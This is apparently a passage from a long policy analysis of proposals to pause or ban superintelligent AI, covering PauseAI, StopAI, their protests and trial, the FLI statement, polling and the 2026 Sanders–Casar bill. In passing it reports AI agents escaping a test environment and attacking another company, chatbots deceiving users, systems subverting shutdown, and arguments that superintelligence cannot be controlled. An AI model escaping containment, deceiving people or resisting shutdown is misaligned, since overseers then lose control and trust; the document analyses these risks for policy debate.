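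The charter probably didn't replace the proposal, since a copy of the proposal captured by AI for Less Suffering (2026) in April still had the 2025 version's section on treaty-making. The charter is also meant to introduce outsiders to the organisation, so it may be a looser summary. The two texts are consistent if the standards forbid dangerous training until somebody solves alignment. A government that wanted a short pause could still quote the charter and claim to have met PauseAI's demand.

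### StopAI's argument from unprovable safety

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI before they founded StopAI in 2024. They wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience, but PauseAI requires its members to obey the law. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out. A press release by StopAI (2025) lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen.

In a proposal from around the beginning of 2025, StopAI called on governments to ban AGI permanently. It defines AGI as an AI more intelligent and economically productive than any single human in every domain, a much higher bar than the usual definition. The group expects such a system to become superintelligent quickly. It gives several reasons for a ban, including mass unemployment and the end of democracy, but its case for making the ban permanent depends on the argument that no experiment can ever show that an AI smarter than people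 will never want something that leads to human extinction. StopAI holds that building such an AI without that evidence would be wrong, even to cure cancer or fix the climate, and concludes that people should never build it.

StopAI is right that experiments cannot prove that something will hold "for ever", because every experiment lasts a limited time and covers a limited range of situations. A capable AI would also change the world around it, and so keep encountering situations that nobody had tested.

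The problem with the rule that people may not build what they cannot prove safe forever is that, applied consistently, it would also forbid vaccines and dams. No trial can show that a vaccine will never cause harm, and no engineer can show that a dam will always stand. StopAI's best reply is that these failures leave survivors who can withdraw the vaccine or rebuild the dam, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. StopAI comes close to this reply when it argues that acting too early is better than acting too late because people cannot turn off a superintelligence.

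Irreversibility justifies a much stricter standard of evidence, but it is less clear that it justifies a demand for proof. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists could not conclusively rule this out by experiment. They answered that cosmic rays had produced higher-energy collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it, and the laboratory went ahead. Developers of superintelligence have no comparable natural record, and no well-tested theory to use instead. The collider case therefore supports demanding far better evidence than they have now, but it is also an example of people reasonably accepting less than proof when the feared outcome was extinction.

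Demanding proof of safety also means treating a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance. Nor does it help anyone choose when both options carry irreversible risks. Advanced AI might help to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation, and nobody can prove that going without it for ever is safe either.

### Can anyone prove that control is impossible?

StopAI calls AI safety an illusion and holds that the control problem, how to control an AI smarter than people, has no solution. Some researchers have published arguments for similar conclusions.

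The most precise argument comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a procedure could perfectly tell whether any given program will harm people. For any harmless program, someone could write a second program that runs the first and then does some harm if the first ever stops. Checking the second program for harm would then reveal whether the first one stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

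The proof is valid, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. Developers need to verify only the program they are building, and they can choose to build only programs they can verify. Engineers already do this on a small scale. In 2009 a team in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires, although no general procedure can verify every operating system.

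That answer leaves today's developers with a serious problem. People wrote seL4 with a proof in mind, whereas training a large neural network produces billions of numbers that nobody designed. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program must not do, and nobody has written one for harming people. AI can now produce machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, which helps with the first difficulty but does little for the second.

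The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects several other kinds of argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). One is that perfect obedience is impossible, because nothing an AI does can count as obeying an order to disobey. This is true but not very worrying, since a safe system could ignore a senseless order. Yampolskiy's argument about delegation is harder to answer. An AI that follows every instruction to the letter will carry out the mistaken ones, while an AI that does what it judges best for people takes the decision away from them. Any design in between gives up some obedience or some good judgement. People accept the same trade-off with doctors and judges, whom they cannot fully control, but they can dismiss a doctor, and it is disputed whether they could dismiss a superintelligence.

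These arguments show that no universal safety test is possible and that perfect obedience makes no sense as a goal, but not that every superintelligence would be unsafe. This matters because the two groups disagree about whether alignment can be solved. StopAI is confident that it can't, while PauseAI regards the question as open and would also make the ban permanent if alignment turned out to be unsolvable.

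### StopAI's demands and the cap of 10¹² FLOP

StopAI proposes a US federal agency to enforce the ban, whose members would understand AI at an expert level and gain nothing from its development. StopAI considers it most important that they believe the control problem is impossible to solve, because it thinks people who believed otherwise would fail to do what a permanent ban requires. This requirement would exclude Yudkowsky, who thinks people could in principle make a superintelligent system safe. It would also leave nobody in the agency inclined to notice if StopAI were wrong about the control problem. Legislators can make a ban permanent in law without requiring officials to believe that the problem is unsolvable.

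StopAI's proposal is far harsher on existing AI than MIRI's treaty is. Governments would destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level and disband the companies, or parts of companies, that build them. They would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. StopAI also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and destroy any that already exists. Members of each profession would have the right to vote AI tools out of their work. These last demands have more to do with jobs, fraud and copyright than with extinction.

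StopAI would begin with a compute cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the amount it thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4. It expects better algorithms to make that cap obsolete, so it wants to lower it in advance to 10¹² FLOP for anything that uses a neural network. The lower cap is ten trillion times smaller and seems to come from a confusion of units. StopAI describes it as "1 teraFLOP" and compares it with the 80 teraFLOPs of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. But Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations a second, while a cap on training limits the total number of operations.

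A modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would reach StopAI's cap in a thousandth of a second. Watson itself would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. StopAI says the cap would leave room for some innovation in specialised AI, but a standard image-recognition network needs about ten billion operations to learn from a single picture, so it would reach the cap after about a hundred pictures. A very small network that reads handwritten digits might just stay under the cap.

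Perhaps StopAI meant to limit the speed of the computer. A machine that does 10¹² operations a second would perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year. That is thirty million times the literal cap, but only a few millionths of the operations used to train GPT-4. Such a limit would be strict but usable, at least until people connected many of these machines.

StopAI would phase out larger neural networks gradually to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, but it prefers a swift phase-out to a slow one because it considers collapse better than extinction. That preference is reasonable if those are the alternatives. But a network just over the cap would have taken about a ten-trillionth of GPT-4's computation, so shutting it down would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

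StopAI has changed leaders since it wrote the proposal. Matthew Hall, then its interim leader, told Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that the group wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. StopAI (2026) made the same demand in a post it had pinned to its Bluesky page by January. Neither statement mentions AGI, the main target of the earlier proposal, and a ban on superintelligence alone could still allow AI as capable as a human. The group has not been consistent, however. Morgan (2026), writing in February, gives its goal as a ban on both AGI and superintelligence, and before a trial later that year, StopAI members called for an end to the development of both.

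The current leaders still want the ban to be permanent. It is unclear whether they still want the cap of 10¹² FLOP and the test of officials' beliefs, because these later statements neither repeat nor withdraw those demands.

### Blockades, a trial and a jail sentence

PauseAI hopes that public pressure will lead governments to a treaty, while StopAI wants to draw 3.5% of the population into active, peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. The 3.5% figure comes from political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns against governments. StopAI admits that it only illustrates the power of peaceful protest, since research on overthrowing dictators may not apply to a campaign against a technology. StopAI also thinks a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly blocking the entrances to AI offices and data centres.

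Because the leading companies are American, StopAI would start in the United States. If the Chinese and Russian governments then refused to stop, it would help people in those countries resist them peacefully. StopAI writes that its members should be prepared to die in that effort. This plan is a much less definite answer to foreign competition than a treaty with inspectors.

On Saturday 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told them they could continue their protest if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, police issued citations and cut the chain.

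Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher from Berkeley, was one of the protesters and the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes her plan to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her defence team also wanted OpenAI's Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI. Their investigator served him with a subpoena on stage at a public event in November 2025, but the court quashed it the following month.

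In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, including trespass and interfering with a business. Jurors were not persuaded that the fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). A necessity defence generally requires a real danger, no adequate lawful alternative, and some reason to think the crime would prevent the harm. Police had offered these protesters a lawful alternative a few feet away. Companies train their models in data centres, so chaining an office door on a Saturday was unlikely to delay a training run. Kaufmyn said she wanted to sound the alarm. Civil disobedience has often served that purpose, but a public warning doesn't fit the necessity defence very well.

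Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives its length as seven days, but Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) and ynet give fourteen, as does Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026), which includes an interview with her from jail. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but it is more accurate to call her the first to receive a jail sentence, because officers had booked Reichstadter into the same county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

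Max Tegmark called the trial farcical. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes him contrasting a 69-year-old woman jailed for nonviolent protest with AI executives who remain free although they say their products may cause human extinction. The contrast mainly shows that the law prohibits chaining a door but allows companies to build dangerous AI. A court could not have changed that, and ban advocates want legislators to change it.

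The protests have brought StopAI attention but few visible recruits. About 20 members attended its press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come. Kaufmyn's sentence attracted far more coverage, including reports in Britain and Israel. StopAI's proposal cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence, but answering a poll takes far less commitment than risking arrest.

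Others have used similar tactics without any known link to StopAI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour occupation. Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025, shortly after leaving StopAI, and film-maker Michaël Trazzi joined him from outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of another hunger strike at Anthropic. Pho (2026) notes in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that few AI safety advocates are open to such drastic measures, even though they think the danger is urgent.

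### Violence and the talk of extinction

StopAI nearly fell apart in November 2025. Hall had begun to widen the group's message beyond extinction because, he said, people who get too scared tend to shut down. Kirchner apparently thought this strayed too far from the group's more radical message. Morgan recounts that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, returned to ask for access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but StopAI expelled him, and he then disappeared.

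A member of StopAI warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, but StopAI members told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026.

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Fortune's *Anti-AI Sentiment Is Rising and It's Starting to Turn Violent* (2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Two days after the attack police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether Altman was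 the target.

Both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over about two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "close to midnight" and time to act. PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On StopAI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting.

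Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, blames their leaders' rhetoric. She argues that constant predictions of extinction can radicalise young, anxious people in search of a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent, and she names Yudkowsky among those responsible. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He distinguishes people who want to regulate or pause a technology from those who want to destroy it by force, and warns that ignoring peaceful critics can breed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, says nonviolent organising matters all the more because it gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

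The cases of two troubled young men can't show how talk of extinction affects its audience as a whole. But some people in StopAI share part of Weiss-Blatt's concern. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, responded to Kirchner's disappearance by asking activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn also thought that anxiety about catastrophe had driven Kirchner away. Their worry doesn't make the prediction false. People who believe it can hardly be expected to keep quiet, but they can choose how certain to sound, how exact a date to give and what to offer frightened listeners.

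StopAI's commitment to nonviolence is also stronger than its reasons for it. In its proposal, StopAI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does, but the reason it gives is that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. It also says that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead", and that peaceful disobedience may fail too. A follower who accepts this reasoning and decides that peaceful protest has failed has little reason to stay peaceful. StopAI members offered a better reason at a vigil in late 2025, when they prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of people who work at AI companies, and called those lives sacred.

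## Bans on superintelligence alone, in a public statement and in a bill

The proposals of PauseAI and StopAI would halt or dismantle much of the existing AI industry. A narrower proposal would ban only superintelligence and allow other AI, including chatbots, coding assistants and programs that help chemists find drugs. It would affect companies and their customers much less, and politicians who disagree about nearly everything else have endorsed it. But it works only if officials can tell forbidden AI from permitted AI early enough to act. The signatories of a 2025 public statement could support a ban without solving that problem, but two members of the US Congress had to solve it when they wrote a bill in 2026. The most serious objections to their bill concern where it sets the boundary between forbidden and permitted AI.

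### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of March 2023, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, which could have ended while the danger remained. The new statement sets no end date, compute cap or list of forbidden research, and makes no demands about products already on sale.

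More than 15,000 people signed on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signers included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement about extinction but not this one, which calls for a ban on the superintelligence that OpenAI openly aims to build.

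The signatories did not all want the same ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch press release dated five months later, quotes many of them. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, so that the world can "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell says the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

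All of them could sign because the two conditions are minimum conditions. Governments may not lift the prohibition before both are met, but the sentence does not oblige them to lift it afterwards. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who expects to see safe superintelligence in ten years can therefore both sign without compromising. Although the statement describes a conditional ban, the signatures are not evidence that all the signatories want one.

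The main criticism of the statement is that its terms are too vague to become law. The statement does not define superintelligence, and the institute has defined it in two ways. The definition published with the statement covers AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition in the press release requires only "most" cognitive tasks and omits "significantly". A system that outperformed every mathematician, programmer and lawyer, but was poor at running a building site or calming a frightened child, would not meet the first definition but might well meet the second.

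The statement's conditions are also loose. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, who would enforce the prohibition, or which public must agree. Americans might accept superintelligence while Indians or Brazilians, who would bear the same risk, did not. Defenders can fairly reply that a sentence written for tens of thousands of signatures is not a draft law, and that MIRI's treaty shows how somebody could supply the missing details. But if the statement only expresses a direction, nobody can cite it as support for any particular law, since signatories such as Bannon and Rice might not agree on, for example, an international inspectorate.

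When the statement appeared, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that summer, objected that nobody can show superintelligence to be safe without building it. A ban that ends once superintelligence is safe would therefore need an authorised place to build it, probably under a group of governments with a monopoly on the technology. That group might hold more power than any company now, so people who signed because they feared concentrated power could end up helping to create such a body.

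The objection has some force, because MIRI's hypothetical sequence ends with the world building superintelligence together. But governments would have to create such a body only when somebody wanted to lift the ban, and the second condition would then give the public a say in who builds the system as well as whether anyone does. Ball's premise is also open to dispute. Engineers license a new type of nuclear reactor based on theory, calculations and component tests before anyone has run one. AI has no comparable theory yet, and whether it could ever have one bears on the lifting conditions themselves.

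### What the polls measured

The institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The poll does not support the conclusion of Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 95% are all the people who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion and people who would welcome superintelligence under good rules. The relevant figure is 64%, and more than a third of the sample disagreed or were unsure.

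It is also unclear from the answers how absolute a ban people want. Someone who would ban superintelligence permanently and someone who would wait five years for better tests can both agree that nobody should build it before it is safe. In the 2023 poll that StopAI cites, which used a blunter question, 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Anyone who wants outright prevention should also want prevention until scientists are satisfied, so the conditional question should have drawn noticeably more support, but it drew only one percentage point more. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different samples two years apart, but it suggests that many respondents were expressing unease about the technology without thinking much about when a ban should end.

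Milder measures get somewhat larger majorities in polls. In polling that the Future of Life Institute reported in the month of the launch, nearly 70% of American voters, and the same share of Republicans, called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. A Gallup survey from spring 2025 is more informative because its question included a tradeoff. 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Neither result shows support for a ban, because oversight and safety rules are compatible with building superintelligence.

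Poll results could depend heavily on how the question is worded. A pollster might ask, "Should companies be free to build AI smarter than any human before scientists know it is safe?" or "Should American companies have to stop work on the most advanced AI even if Chinese companies carry on?" Both questions describe the bill that Congress received in 2026, but the first mentions only the danger and the second only a drawback, so they probably wouldn't produce the same majority. The polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with superintelligence, but not what they would give up to prevent it.

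### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants to make building superintelligence a crime. It usually briefs legislators one at a time, then asks for their public support. The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, was more specific than the Future of Life Institute's statement a year later. It proposed that governments keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years and ban AI that can break out of its computing environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. A licensing system would cover powerful models outside the bans.

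A 20-year ban gives researchers and governments a known period to prepare, which makes planning easier, but its length does not depend on how the preparation goes. *A Narrow Path* deals with this partly by treating the 20 years as a minimum. It also has separate bans on escape and self-improvement, which an AI might be capable of before it reaches superintelligence. These bans matter more for what came later, because the American bill of 2026 takes the same approach.

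By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. That is a small minority of Parliament, but a large number for a subject few politicians had discussed two years before. The text they supported is much milder than the group's own aim and does not propose a new crime. It describes superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security, endorses specialised AI for science and medicine, and calls on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A member could consistently sign it and later vote against a ban, so the count mainly measures how many legislators are willing to call superintelligence a danger in public.

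### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, and the Senate bill is S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company.

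The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar argue that this threshold has been crossed and that nobody has stopped development. Their bill would therefore not depend on another trigger.

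The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems that show certain warning signs of it. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. The United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would not depend on reaching one.

The bill gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarises the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The first definition changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's outline of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,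 had covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

| Definition of superintelligence | How good the system must be | At how many cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, with the statement | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all |
| Future of Life Institute, press release | Better than all humans | Most |
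| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | As good as humans | A broad range |
| Bill as introduced, 23 September | Better than humans | Most |

The September outline would have banned AGI as the term is usually understood, because such a system matches human performance over a broad range of tasks. Axios notes that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If so, the sponsors' first definition would have made Astra illegal.

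The introduced version's definition is narrower, but still much broader than the one published with the Future of Life Institute's statement. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and a court would have to choose. Current models can already outdo an average adult at many written tasks, from translating Portuguese to proving theorems, so a prosecutor using that standard could argue that superintelligence already exists. The specialist standard would bring the definition close to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence".

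The second definition is very similar to the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and testing whether a system meets it is just as unsafe. The treaty relies on its training limits instead. Sanders and Casar chose a different solution, which is the most contested part of their bill.

### The precursor characteristics

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to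 deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. When they announced the bill, the sponsors also named subverting shutdown commands as one ability they wanted to ban.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company that made the system. A law that covered only public releases would let a company keep its most capable model private and use it to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin.

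The list's purpose is sound because a law that bans only finished superintelligence could take effect too late if AI improves itself quickly. But the abilities that come just before superintelligence may also be the ones that make AI useful, and some products already on the market may have some of them.

The word "possess" extends the ban far beyond the leading laboratories. A university that has downloaded a powerful public model possesses it, and so does a cloud company that stores a copy for a customer. If the model displays one of the six characteristics, both would apparently be breaking the law, even if neither trained it.

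### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

Schlangen's central objection is that the bill would make existing AI illegal, and he relies largely on the sponsors' own statements. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions closely follow items on the list, so the bill would forbid today's models if the sponsors are right about them.

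Evidence from the companies supports the sponsors' description, at least for research. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that in September OpenAI's systems were routinely finishing research tasks that would take its staff days. A defender of the bill could reasonably reply that doing a quarter of the work does not automate "the process", which still depends on people for the rest, but the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" the research.

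The best evidence on acceleration is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Schlangen's summary, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A doubling would count as great acceleration in most contexts, but the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure and probably easier for AI to improve at than research whose goal is unclear.

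Other items on the list are, if anything, easier to meet. Developers still can't reliably stop models from lying to users, so nearly every capable chatbot sometimes deceives humans. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools arguably modifies its own functions. On biological weapons, the sponsors cited the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign of what might follow. Which systems would count depends largely on how the new department and the courts would interpret "displays" and "capacity". An occasional false answer is very different from a sustained plan to mislead an operator, and a sensible regulator would treat them differently. The objection is still largely right, because companies could not safely assume that a regulator or prosecutor would be sensible when the penalty is prison.

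Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the temporary pause covers all AI, but it does not address the precursor ban, a separate rule with no minimum model size. A fairly small model that is good at breaking into computers would be exempt from the pause but still illegal under the precursor ban.

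Under the sponsors' outline, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but for other systems it would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This suggests that Sanders and Casar expect some existing models to have such capabilities and want companies to fix those models and keep them. If the capabilities can be removed, this would make the bill much less drastic than Schlangen suggests.

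It may not be possible to remove some of the listed abilities without also removing useful ones. A model that writes excellent software can write the software used to train AI, and nobody knows how to remove the second skill while keeping the first. Finding security flaws raises the same problem, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Companies can train a model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that blocks them, but the model keeps the ability, and users often find a wording that brings it out. Refusals may therefore not satisfy a law that bans the ability itself.

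Congress could instead define the first characteristic by a measurement. Anthropic's safety policy already contains such a definition. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy applies the term "dramatically accelerated progress" when the company observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power. A numerical threshold like this would give companies fair warning and would not cover a model that merely helps a programmer.

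Even so, people can disagree about whether a company has met the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read the published report and concluded that the company had probably met it already. The standard also describes the pace of a whole company, which takes months to observe, so an inspector could not check it by testing one model before release. A ban based on this standard would be fairer than the present text but would take effect later, perhaps too late if the acceleration is as fast as critics fear.

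Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to punish systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. This objection is weak, because laws commonly forbid possessing explosives or enriched uranium before anybody has been hurt. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. However, an inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but could measure almost nothing on the precursor list in the same way.

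### The pause, the charters and the prison terms

The temporary pause has a clearer boundary. It covers "advanced AI", which according to Stan means any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure PauseAI proposed in 2024. Companies could keep training smaller models during the pause, as long as those models showed none of the precursor characteristics.

Better training methods would weaken the compute cap, as they would any fixed cap. After about three and a half years of progress at the long-run rate, a training run just under the cap could produce a model as good as Grok 4. The precursor ban would still apply to such a model, which is probably the best argument for having both rules. The list of characteristics is hard to check, unlike the compute cap, but it would not need amending as training becomes more efficient.

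The pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. This condition is unusual because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to make AI safe. The bill also lets the department decide how strict the rules are, so a department run by AI enthusiasts could make them lenient.

The opposite danger is that the pause never ends. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, the Senate has to confirm a new cabinet secretary, and Congress has to provide the money. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a smaller agency, in July 2010. It opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because senators who disliked the agency itself had blocked any nominee. Here, by contrast, opponents of the pause would want the department running quickly, and supporters of the pause might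 find fault with every nominee.

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would provide scientific advice. The process resembles how governments license drugs, and in principle it would let frontier development resume.

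The permanent ban might prevent that. A charter presumably does not excuse a company from the rule against precursor characteristics, so the department could approve only advanced systems without them. If the characteristics are as common in capable models as the sponsors believe, the department could approve very few systems. The bill's temporary pause would then be effectively permanent, and the charter system would mostly license models weaker than the ones people use now. Sanders and Casar may regard that as the right result, but they present the bill as a pause on advanced AI followed by regulated development.

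People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the September outline would subject companies to the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. According to Reason, criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. AI developers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will have until they have trained it, so an engineer who starts a large training run knows that a forbidden ability might appear. A prosecutor could call starting the run reckless, and the engineer could answer that careful testing during the run made the risk justifiable.

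Ban advocates may see this uncertainty as an advantage, since it gives every engineer a personal reason to avoid work that comes close to being illegal. But it would also discourage companies from testing their systems, because a company that tested for deception and found it would have documented its own offence, while one that never ran the test could plead ignorance. Laws with severe penalties often solve this by protecting those who report a problem promptly, and a revised bill would need a similar clause.

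### A permanent ban or a high bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the AI industry for years and asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, but he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), within hours of the announcement and before the full text was public. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. He objects to a permanent ban by the United States alone, which he expects would leave the country behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI abilities, and that vague tests would let authoritarian officials manipulate the rules.

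Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing narrow tools and any system they can reasonably expect to be well below the frontier in software development, hacking and the ability to act on its own. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient.

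This is more precise than the sentence Aguirre's institute had put to the public a year earlier. It specifies who must provide the evidence and what kind of body must accept it, but it still doesn't name the authority or define "sufficient". It also avoids the word "superintelligence", so it needs no definition of the term. Instead, it uses the current frontier as its reference point, but the frontier moves. If "current" means the frontier on the day somebody applies, the permitted level would rise with every approved model.

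Marcus argues that a demanding condition would give companies an incentive to meet it. A company that solved alignment could then sell the result, while under the Sanders and Casar bill it would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. This is a good reason to prefer a conditional ban if the authority that decides whether the condition has been met is competent and independent. The argument for a permanent ban is that when one favourable decision is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, companies will spend heavily to obtain it and will be inclined to present doubtful evidence in the best light. A ban without a lifting condition leaves no such authority to lobby, though companies could still lobby Congress.

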